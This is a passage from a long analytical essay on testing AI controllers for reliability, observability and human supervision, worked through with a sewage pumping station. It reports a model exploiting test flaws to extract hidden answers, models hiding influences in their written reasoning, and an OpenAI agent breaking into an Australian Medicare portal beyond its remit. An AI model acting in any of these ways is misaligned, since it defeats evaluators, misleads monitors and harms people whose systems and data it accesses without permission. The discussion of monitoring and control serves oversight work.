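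Minor events do not always predict serious ones. In 43 percent of the vehicle collisions in Waymo's data, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Halving the number of these collisions might have no effect on the number of serious injuries. A near miss is better evidence about a harm when the two share a cause. If water almost reaches the street because the controller reacted late, that is a warning about spills, whereas briefly exceeding the pump speed limit in dry weather may only be a warning about pump wear.

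Unsafe omissions are the easiest to overlook because they leave no command in the log. The company can find them by running the old float-switch rules in software alongside the controller and recording each time the rules would have started a pump and the controller didn't. Often waiting will have been justified, for example because it saved energy while the well had plenty of room, so an engineer should first review the cases where the water was already high.

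## Measuring predictability under operating conditions

A pump controller's dangerous mistakes are hard to plan for, even when they are rare, if engineers cannot predict when they will happen. If engineers know that the controller performs badly when inflow exceeds 120 litres a second, they can write that limit into its operating envelope and return the pumps to the float switches before inflow reaches it. They cannot set such a limit if the mistakes seem to come at random.

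Predictability has four parts, which need separate measurements because a system can do well on one and badly on another.

| Property | Measurement | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Same result on repeated runs | Share of tasks on which the system succeeds in all of k attempts | Eight runs of one storm with slightly different sensor noise |
| Stable performance when conditions change | Performance in each condition, and in the worst one | Time within the forecast band: 97% in dry weather, 68% in storms |
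| Confidence that matches accuracy | Calibration error | Gap between the stated chance of staying in the band and how often the water does |
| Failures within known bounds | Share of outputs outside agreed limits | Commands that break the pump-speed limits, and the largest excess |

### Repeated runs

If a system succeeds on 90 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. Its chance of at least one success in eight is almost 100 percent. The chance of at least one success is a fair measure for a programmer, who can throw away seven bad drafts. The operator of a pump controller needs the chance of eight successes in a row, because the controller gets only one attempt at each storm.

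However, attempts at the same task are often not independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports results for an agent running GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A system that averages 90 percent might likewise fail every time on the same tenth of its tasks. It would then pass all eight attempts on 90 percent of tasks, instead of the 43 percent expected if attempts were independent. Such failures are much easier to manage, because engineers can identify those tasks and keep the system off them.

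Even a deterministic controller needs repeated runs, because a plant never produces the same input twice. Engineers should repeat a storm test, say eight times, with small changes in sensor noise and timing. If the second pump starts at nearly the same water level in every run, they can forecast what the controller will do. If the pumps race in one of the eight runs, tiny differences in input are switching the controller between two behaviours, which a single test would probably have missed.

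### Performance by condition

The station's trouble in storms didn't show in its annual average because storms fill so few hours. With the dry-weather figure at 97 percent, the storm figure could fall to 47 percent before the average missed its 95 percent target. The company should therefore set a target for each condition and judge the controller by the condition in which it does worst.

The change can also be expressed as the ratio of performance in the difficult condition to normal performance, which is 68 / 97, or 0.70, for the station. A system that performs equally badly in all conditions still gets a high ratio, so the ratio should be reported with the worst figure, not in place of it.

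When engineers look for the condition in which a controller performs worst, chance alone can also make one condition look worse than the others. Suppose a controller has a 90 percent chance of success in each of 20 conditions, and engineers test it ten times in each. There is about a 77 percent chance that it will succeed seven times or fewer in at least one condition. Before they conclude that the controller can't handle snowmelt, for example, they should test it many more times in that condition.

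### Confidence and limits

Some systems produce a confidence score with an output. Calibration error measures how far these scores are from the system's actual accuracy. To calculate it, engineers group the outputs by confidence score, find the gap in each group between the average score and the share of outputs that were correct, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

Suppose the controller estimates each hour how likely the water is to stay within its forecast band. In 900 hours it estimates 95 percent, and the water stays within the band 97 percent of the time. In the other 100 it estimates 90 percent, and the water stays within the band only 60 percent of the time. The calibration error is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30, or just 4.8 percentage points, even though the estimates were 30 points too high in those 100 hours. If those hours were the stormy ones, the controller was badly overconfident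 when an engineer might have relied on its estimate.

Discrimination is the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, and a system can be well calibrated without it. For example, a system that states 80 percent confidence in every output and is right 80 percent of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence scores don't show which fifth of its outputs to check.

To measure failures, the company agrees on limits before testing and counts the outputs that fall outside them. If the controller issues a command every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, and 210 are outside the speed limits, the failure rate is 0.2 percent. If all 210 came during storms, when the controller issues only about 4,200 commands, the rate in those hours is 5 percent. A separate limiter could block all 210 and prevent any harm, but engineers would still want to know why the controller kept issuing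 commands they hadn't expected. They should also record the largest excess, because they can't call the failures bounded without knowing how large they get.

### The agent reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures all four properties in agents built on language models. It uses "predictability" only for the confidence measures and "safety" only for how seriously agents break rules. Both terms have broader meanings here.

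The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The 165 GAIA tasks require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The study used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

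Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions five ways, changed the format of the data, and injected faults such as failed connections with 20 percent probability. They asked the agents to rate their own confidence after finishing, and used a language model to judge whether the agents had broken any rules.

| Dimension | The twelve metrics | Main findings |
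|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Outcomes varied in all models; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | Faults, changed formats, reworded instructions | Most models coped well with faults and formats; many were sensitive to rewording |
| Confidence | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines them | Calibration improved in recent models; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
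| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem. Operators therefore can't assume that upgrading to a stronger model will make their agents more predictable.

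The score for consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. One that succeeds 60 percent of the time on every task scores 0.04. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first agent's failures can be prevented by not assigning it the tasks it fails.

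The safety score multiplies the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations and subtracts the product from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent with minor violations on 4 percent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with severe violations on 1 percent, although a utility would hardly treat the two alike. Rabanser and colleagues do leave safety out of their overall average, so that good scores on other measures can't hide rare severe failures.

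Agents appeared better calibrated on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, which included faulty ones, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Similarly, the pumping station controller's poor storm figure may reflect a bad forecast from the simulator. Engineers could check this by simulating the old float switches in the same storms and comparing the results with the station's records.

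Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability. They accept that a model that is always right would also be reliable, but say current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Their argument is convincing for language-model agents. It is weaker for a small controller with a few inputs, which might be nearly perfect within a narrow operating envelope, but the company would still have to test the controller across that envelope to find out.

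The study's tasks involve no physical equipment, and it relies on only five runs. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of passing all five, so a perfect record is weak evidence that an agent is more reliable than that. The confidence ratings also came after the agents had finished, but a pump operator needs them before a command takes effect. The study's figures therefore don't apply to a control room, but its method does, as does its recommendation that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be useful if a person checks its work but unacceptable without that check.

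### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

METR's time horizons show how much shorter a task must be for a model to qualify for it when the required success rate rises. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's 50 percent and 80 percent horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates.

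Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80 percent horizon was three hours and six minutes according to Blockchain News, a weak source, and four hours according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. On either figure, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent cuts the horizon to a quarter or less.

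Even 80 percent would be a poor success rate for a pump. If the 50 percent horizon were exactly 16 hours, extending the same curve would put the 99 percent horizon at roughly four to ten minutes. This is only an extrapolation, and METR publishes no 99 percent horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

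METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that called for judgement. For instance, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Finishing such tasks 50 percent of the time is very different from finishing them 80 percent of the time, so the pair of figures for Mythos is still the better illustration.

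The measurements are also imprecise. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs where the model exploited flaws in the test, such as by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

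A utility has further reasons to be cautious about time horizons. METR acknowledges, in a passage that Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes, whereas one wrong command at a utility can flood a street. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Naam puts the 80 percent horizon on real internal tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, although he is arguing for a position and adjusted OpenAI's figure himself, in the company's favour. A single horizon also can't show how much success varies between kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing certain infrastructure code.

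A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to complete it, not how long an agent can safely run alone. A 16-hour horizon therefore does not justify leaving an agent in charge of a plant overnight.

### Testing the operating envelope

No published benchmark includes this company's wet well, so its engineers have to test the controller themselves, across the whole operating envelope and somewhat beyond it. Before each test, they should write down the result they expect. If the controller fails exactly where they predicted, its performance is poor but predictable, and they can adjust its operating limits accordingly.

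Replay tests the controller on records of past disturbances, such as ten years of storms. Engineers can't use the recorded water levels directly, because the float switches were running the pumps when those levels were recorded. They must calculate from the recorded inflow the levels that the controller's pumping would have produced.

Simulation adds worn pumps, wells that start nearly full, and storms worse than any on record. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real control computer to a well simulated in real time. This can reveal problems that a pure simulation misses, such as a command that arrives two seconds late or a sensor value in the wrong units.

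Sensor faults warrant separate tests. A sensor that stops reporting is easy to notice, but one that freezes at a normal reading gives the controller no sign that anything is wrong. Engineers can freeze a reading, shift it slowly, or cut it off for a minute, and record what the pumps do each time.

Operators need to know what a pump will do if communications fail and commands stop arriving. Suppose it keeps running at its last speed, removing 60 litres a second, while the inflow rises to 120. If the well has 60 cubic metres of spare capacity, it will overflow in about 17 minutes. Holding the last speed may be acceptable if the link usually returns within five minutes. Otherwise, the float switches should take over before the well overflows.

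Combined events are the hardest to cover. Eight kinds of fault make 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, even without variations in weather. Engineers can't test every combination thoroughly, so they should start with those that share a cause. Suppose storms occupy 4 percent of the year and the link is down for 0.1 percent, or nearly nine hours. If outages were independent of storms, the two would overlap for about 21 minutes a year. If storms cause half the downtime, the overlap is more than four hours.

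Thapa and colleagues define trustworthy operation partly by operating conditions, including inputs unlike the training data, degraded readings, missing information and emergency time pressure. They also note that security research often assumes a transparent model and a controlled test environment, while operators have black-box products, old equipment and a service that can't stop. For a pumping station, this is a reason to buy a test rig, since operators can't block the sewer to test the controller.

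### Drift

Test results go out of date as the plant changes. New housing may send more rain into the sewer, exposing the controller to inflows that were rare in testing. A pump may wear, so that the same speed moves less water. Such changes, called drift, can make a controller less predictable even if its software hasn't changed.

Engineers detect drift by comparing recent data with data from the tests. They can compare the inputs, such as the range of inflows, or forecast errors, such as the difference between expected and actual water level. A change in the inputs gives an earlier warning but may be harmless. A change in forecast errors shows that something no longer behaves as expected.

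Small, steady changes in forecast error are easy to miss in daily noise, but adding up the errors can reveal them. Suppose the daily error in the water-level forecast averages zero, with a standard deviation of 4 centimetres, and a worn pump then raises the average to 2 centimetres. Each day the monitor adds that day's error to a running total, subtracts 1 centimetre, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 32 centimetres. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, this method detects the worn pump after about four weeks on average and raises a false alarm about once every two years. A lower threshold would detect the wear sooner but give operators more false alarms.

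A drift monitor, like an average, can miss changes that occur only in rare conditions. If the controller's behaviour has changed only in storms, the errors from a few stormy days will be lost among those from hundreds of dry days. Storms therefore need a separate running total, even though it will accumulate data slowly.

A vendor's update can also suddenly change a system's behaviour. Each update calls for new envelope tests, because relying on the monitor to detect changes would expose the public to untested behaviour.

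### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo's robotaxis had encountered dark signals before, but never so many at once.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The company explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a car may also ask remote human staff for a confirmation check before it proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco power outage, but their requests arrived in a concentrated spike that created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*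 (2025) reports that videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog grows. Suppose ten people each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in all. On a normal day, five requests arrive each minute and no car waits long. If a power cut raises that to 25, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. This delay occurs even though the staff work at their usual speed and each car operates as designed.

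Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats every car as independent. Testing one car at a dark junction, even a thousand times, would not have revealed this problem.

Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dead signals. It reports that police had to direct traffic by hand and that the city's Department of Emergency Management advised residents to stay home. City officials sharply criticised the stalled cars, according to Hoodline (2025). Both views are plausible, since a city with hundreds of dead signals would have jammed without robotaxis, and stopped cars made it worse. Outsiders can't tell how much worse, because Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests, the length of the waits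 or the number of cars that stalled. The total of 7,000 crossings doesn't resolve this, since long stops equal to only 1 percent of that number would have left 70 cars blocking streets.

As the outage continued, Waymo paused its service in the area, had its cars pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending all its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

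The new software gives the cars more autonomy, since they will presumably request fewer confirmations from staff. This may well be right, but Waymo's account doesn't report how often staff corrected the cars' plans, which is the figure needed to justify the change. If staff almost always confirmed the plans, the checks did little but add delay, whereas if they corrected one plan in 50, removing the checks would make the cars significantly less safe.

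A utility that relies on approval requests could hit the same limit. An engineer can answer one pumping station's request to open a bypass valve, but a storm may produce 30 requests within ten minutes. The envelope should therefore include a limit across all stations, such as a maximum number of unanswered requests.

### Crises that nobody tested

After the San Francisco power cut, Phil Koopman argued that regulators would be derelict if they did not now demand some proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake might cut power and communications at the same time and also block roads. A software update that relies on information about outages would help little if the information couldn't reach the cars.

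The earthquake is at least a scenario someone can name. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that better technology, including AI, will never remove surprise from crises. People can see some risks without recognising them as risks, and can't imagine others. Some crises make sense only afterwards, and a few never do. If they are right, no list of tests can be complete, and a high score may give operators misplaced confidence in a situation the tests didn't cover.

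The usual reply is that engineers don't have to foresee a crisis, because a monitor only has to detect that conditions no longer match those in which the company tested the controller. At the pumping station, the change in the volume of water in the well must equal the inflow minus what the pumps remove. If the measured flows are equal but the level rises by a centimetre a minute in a well of 40 square metres, nearly seven litres a second are unaccounted for. Whether the cause is a blocked pipe, a faulty meter or something nobody has thought of, the monitor can return control of the pumps to the float switches. Limiting the controller's permissions also helps, because an account that can only set pump speeds can't open the bypass valve, whatever inputs the controller receives.

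The company can test this reply. A separate team could devise disturbances that the controller's engineers have never seen, or withhold data from the ten worst storms on record while the engineers tune the monitor. The useful results are the share of departures from the envelope that the monitor catches, how long it takes to catch them, and how often it raises a false alarm. The tests are limited to what people can imagine, so they provide evidence about how the monitor handles unfamiliar events in general but can't guarantee that it will handle the next one.

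A crisis can also leave every monitored reading within its limits. In San Francisco, each junction probably looked like an ordinary dark junction to the car in front of it, but the number of dark junctions was abnormal. The reply also assumes that the fallback is safe, and Sharma and Pursiainen point out that people, who are often the fallback, judge badly under stress and with too much information. The reply is therefore strongest where a simple device can take over and keep the service running, as the float switches can. It is weaker for a robotaxi, whose fallback is to stop, because a stopped car may block an ambulance.

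## Measuring observability and the time left to intervene

A monitor can return the pumps to the float switches only if the plant's instruments show that something is wrong. Control theory has an exact test for whether the instruments can do this. A system is observable if engineers can work out its internal state from its outputs and known inputs. The state is the set of numbers, such as the water levels in a row of tanks, that together with future inputs determines what happens next.

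### The rank test and two tanks

For a linear system with n state variables, engineers write two equations:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x is the state, u the known inputs and y the sensor readings. The matrix A describes how the state variables affect each other, B how the inputs affect the state variables, and C which state variables the sensors read. To test for observability, engineers stack C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix. The system is observable exactly when that matrix has rank n, which means that n of its rows are linearly independent.

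The test works because each block adds equations about the same unknown state. The readings give Cx, and their rate of change gives CAx once engineers subtract the effect of the known inputs. With n independent equations, engineers can solve for the n unknowns.

Suppose water flows from an upper tank into a lower one and then out through a drain. The tanks have the same floor area, and each loses water in proportion to its level, which is a simplification. If h₁ is the upper level in metres, h₂ the lower level and u the inflow, the levels might change each minute like this:

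dh₁/dt = −0.1h₁ + u

dh₂/dt = 0.1h₁ − 0.05h₂

| Sensor | C | CA | Rank | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tank only | [0, 1] | [0.1, −0.05] | 2 | Yes |
| Upper tank only | [1, 0] | [−0.1, 0] | 1 | No |

With a sensor in the lower tank, engineers can calculate the upper level from how fast the lower one changes. If the lower level is 0.8 metres and rising by 0.06 metres a minute, then 0.06 = 0.1h₁ − 0.04, so the upper level is 1 metre. They can't calculate the lower level from a sensor in the upper tank, because water never flows back up. The sensor would give the same reading whether the lower tank was empty or about to overflow.

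Engineers with only the upper sensor could still simulate the lower tank, and in this example 95 percent of any error in their starting guess would fade within an hour. But if the drain blocked, they would have no reading to correct the simulation.

The rank test can overstate observability because it assumes perfect sensors and correct equations. An error of 0.01 metres a minute in the measured rate of change makes the calculated upper level wrong by 10 centimetres. If the upper tank released only 0.1 percent of its water each minute, the same error would make it wrong by 10 metres, yet the system would still pass the test. A leak in the connecting pipe would also make the upper tank seem emptier than it is. Engineers should therefore calculate the likely error as well as the rank, and repeat the test with each sensor removed to find out which one is essential.

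### What the record has to contain

Nobody can usefully apply the rank test to a language-model agent. Even for a small learned controller, knowing every internal value would not tell an operator why a pump stopped. The practical equivalent is a record that lets an engineer reconstruct each action, including what the system received, what it did, the identity and model version it acted under, and what the plant did next.

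Without a record of the inputs, an engineer can't distinguish a faulty level sensor from a bad decision by the controller. If the controller shares an account with the night shift, nobody can be sure that it issued the command. Without the version number, a fault that began with last month's update looks like one that was always there.

People most often neglect to record how the plant responds, because a command in the log looks like proof that it was carried out. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a panel light showed that a relief valve had received the signal to close. The valve had stuck open, and the operators took more than two hours to realise it. A pumping station should record the bypass valve's actual position as well as the command sent to it.

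The clocks also have to agree. If the AI server's clock runs five seconds ahead of the pump's, the log may show the pump stopping before the command that stopped it, and an engineer could waste time looking for a motor fault.

Thapa and colleagues want an AI system's workflow to stay observable and auditable during emergencies too. This standard is demanding because a storm may cut the communications link that carries the log when the log is valuable. A station can meet the standard more easily if it keeps a local copy of the log and sends it when the link returns.

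### Four targets and how they mislead

The water company can set a number for each part of this. The targets below are illustrative.

| Measure | Calculation | Target at the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Actions logged and attributable | Commands with a complete record, identity and model version ÷ commands that reached the pumps | 99.9%, in storms as well as dry weather |
| Sensor coverage | Quantities that engineers can recover from the instruments ÷ quantities they need in order to follow each path to harm | 100%, even with any one sensor out of service |
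| Detection delay | Time from the start of a fault to the alarm | Under 60 seconds in 95% of tests |
| Test faults detected | Faults detected ÷ faults deliberately introduced | 95% for each kind of fault |

The count of commands that reached the pumps should come from the pumps' own control hardware, because a count from the AI system's log would leave out any commands the log is missing. The station's current score is 88 percent, which means that 12,600 of about 105,000 commands a year have incomplete records. The controller issues only about 4,200 commands a year in storms, so the records of all of them could be incomplete.

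A monitor's average detection delay can look misleadingly short because faults it never detects are left out. If it misses the slowest faults, its average improves. Counting each missed fault as exceeding the delay limit removes the incentive to miss them.

The share of test faults detected depends on which faults the engineers introduce and how many. A monitor that catches 38 of 40 scores 95 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 83 percent. Control-room staff shouldn't know when the tests will happen, or they will watch the screens more closely than usual.

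Some evidence suggests that better monitoring shortens delays. Lee reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive visibility into their operational technology detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, against 42 across the industry. The figures come from Dragos, which sells such monitoring, and companies that buy it may also have more security staff. The gap is large enough that visibility probably explains some of it. But detecting ransomware is a different problem from noticing that a controller has misjudged a storm, and five days would be far too long to leave a pump operating wrongly.

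### Stated reasons and recorded actions

An agent built on a language model can also explain itself in words, either in a summary for the operator or in the reasoning it writes before it acts. These explanations are weaker evidence than the record of its actions, because the model generates them and they are not guaranteed to describe the computation that produced a command. The pump's own hardware logs the arrival of a command independently of the model.

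In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning that a model's written reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

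An agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping. If an agent writes that it intends to delete a log, an operator should take that seriously. But operators shouldn't close an investigation just because the agent gives an innocent explanation. If an agent reports that it slowed a pump because inflow had fallen, an engineer can check the inflow at that minute, and should trust the meter over the report if they disagree.

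### The time left to intervene

An alarm helps only if someone, or something, can still act on it. The condition for a useful intervention is:

detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm

Action time ends when the intervention has taken effect. At a pumping station, that is when the pumps remove water faster than it flows in.

Suppose a fault takes 30 seconds to detect, an operator needs 90 seconds to decide what to do, and the remedy takes 60 seconds to work. If the time to harm is 120 seconds, the remedy takes effect a minute too late, because the whole response takes 180 seconds. Even with instant detection, the response would be too slow, because deciding and acting take 150 seconds. The company would have to automate the response so that it doesn't wait for the operator's decision, or give the operator more time, for example by keeping the water level lower.

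The water company planned to let the controller change pump speeds while a supervisor watched and could interrupt it. At the edge of the operating envelope, the well overflows about 500 seconds (just over eight minutes) after the pumps wrongly stop. If the alarm takes one minute, the operator three, and a remote command 30 seconds, the total is four and a half minutes, and the supervisor can intervene in time. If the remote link is down and a worker has to drive for 20 minutes, the total is 24 minutes, which is far too long at the edge of the envelope and leaves one minute to spare in dry weather. The operating envelope should therefore require a working remote link.

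Averages are misleading here too. An operator who usually decides within three minutes may need ten when another station is already in trouble, which is likely in a storm, as Waymo's backlog of requests showed. The company should time whole drills from fault to recovery, in good and bad conditions, and compare the slow ones with the time to harm.

Thapa and colleagues make the delay between detection and containment one of their five criteria for assurance. A company that adopts this measure should also report the delay before detection, because a fault can go unnoticed for a month and still be contained within a minute of its discovery.

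### Handing over control

Decision and action time both depend on how control passes from the AI system to a person or another system. The main international document on this is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It treats a system as controllable if an authorised person or another external agent can intervene in its functioning. The external agent can be a machine, so float switches could qualify, as could an operator.

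The specification links controllability to observability, because whoever takes over has to know the system's current state and which states it can move to next. In a transfer, one party takes over a set of control points, the places where it can apply commands, and the other releases them. The specification also covers the process and cost of a transfer, how to deal with uncertainty during it, and how to verify that it works.

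Handing control from an AI system to an operator can go wrong in at least two ways. Suppose an operator takes over pump 2 during a storm and speeds it up while the AI system still runs pump 1. The AI system detects the falling water level and slows pump 1 to save energy, which cancels the operator's correction. The opposite fault occurs when the AI system has released both pumps but the operator believes it is still running them. Engineers should test for both faults, and the screen should always show who controls each pump.

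A transfer of control takes time and the operator's attention, and it can disturb the plant. If the float switches stop a pump abruptly when they take over, the surge could damage the pipe, and staff would soon hesitate to use the switches. ISO/IEC TS 8200 is a general framework, so the company still has to set its own limit for a successful transfer. At this station, the limit could be 30 seconds from the request until the new party controls both pumps, with neither pump stopping during the transfer.

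### What experiments show about human supervisors

Companies often defend autonomy by pointing out that a person is monitoring the system. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how effective such monitoring is, mostly in simulators.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Half had an automated aid that was usually right and pointed out events that needed a response. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the other instruments contradicted it. This tendency to trust a machine over other evidence is called automation bias.

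Trained operators miss automation failures too, not just students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put 25 professional pilots in a flight simulator, and the pilots missed about 55 percent of the failures. So the kind of training those pilots had received doesn't remove the problem.

Constant reliability can make automation harder to supervise. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced ‘complacency’*, asked people to steer, manage fuel and supervise an automated monitoring system at the same time. Participants detected 33 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and 82 percent when its reliability rose and fell every ten minutes. When watching the automation was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently. The study therefore supports human supervision when the supervisor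 has no other tasks, but utilities rarely staff their control rooms that way at night.

Supervisors who notice a problem still need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 drivers resume control of a simulated car at 70 miles an hour when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 for those who had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. An allowance of ten seconds would have exceeded both medians and still been too short for some drivers.

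Less time can also mean worse decisions. In *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) warned drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with the shorter warning reacted faster, but generally less well. A drill that measures only how quickly operators respond will therefore miss the effect of a tight deadline on how well they respond.

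These times for drivers don't apply to pump operators, who have minutes rather than seconds to intervene. The finding about attention probably does apply, because the supervisor of a pumping station that runs well for months has just as little to do. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses.

A supervisor is still worth having as an extra layer of protection, but is a poor choice as the only layer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor detects 95 percent of dangerous mistakes, the supervisor responds to 90 percent of those alarms, and 80 percent of the responses come in time. Together they stop 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68 percent, of dangerous mistakes. If there is one dangerous mistake a decade, harm falls from once in 10 years to about once in 32. The interlock that fails once in 100 demands would reduce it to once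 in 1,000 years.

### Alarms that are mostly false

Assuming that a supervisor responds to 90 percent of alarms is optimistic if most of them are false. Suppose one in every 1,000 checks involves a fault, and the monitor detects 95 percent of faults but raises a false alarm on 2 percent of healthy checks. Over 1,000 checks, it produces an average of 0.95 real alarms and about 20 false ones. Only about 4.5 percent of its alarms are real, so an operator who ignored every alarm would be right more than 95 percent of the time.

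Operators respond to fewer alarms when fewer of them are real. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, interrupted people with alarms during a demanding task and varied the share of alarms that were real. About 90 percent of participants matched their responses to that share, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms if a quarter were real. If an operator did the same when only 4.5 percent of alarms were real, then out of every 100 faults, the monitor would catch 95 and the operator would respond to about four. A share that low is well outside the range of the experiment, but even a much weaker effect would undermine the 90 percent assumption.

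Even if the monitor caught every fault, only 4.8 percent of alarms would be real. Cutting false alarms from 2 percent of healthy checks to 0.1 percent would raise that share to 49 percent. The company could also require two bad checks in a row before raising an alarm. If the errors are independent, about 69 percent of alarms would then be real, but the monitor would catch 90 percent of faults instead of 95. The second check also uses up some of the time to harm, and it wouldn't help with a greasy sensor that gives the same wrong reading twice.

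The number of alarms matters as well as their accuracy. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion, according to the UK Health and Safety Executive's report on the accident. Many of those alarms were genuine, but they came every 2.4 seconds on average, too fast for anyone to read, understand and act on each one. The company should set a limit on alarms per operator per hour and measure the rate during storms. An AI monitor that adds its own alarms can breach that limit even if each is justified. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest building AI monitoring into the screens that operators already use, which at least spares them from watching two systems.

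### The Medicare portal

A 2026 breach in Australia shows how long an AI system's actions can go unnoticed even when someone has recorded them. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government health institute, the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

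| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 88 |

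Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, which was still the date in California.

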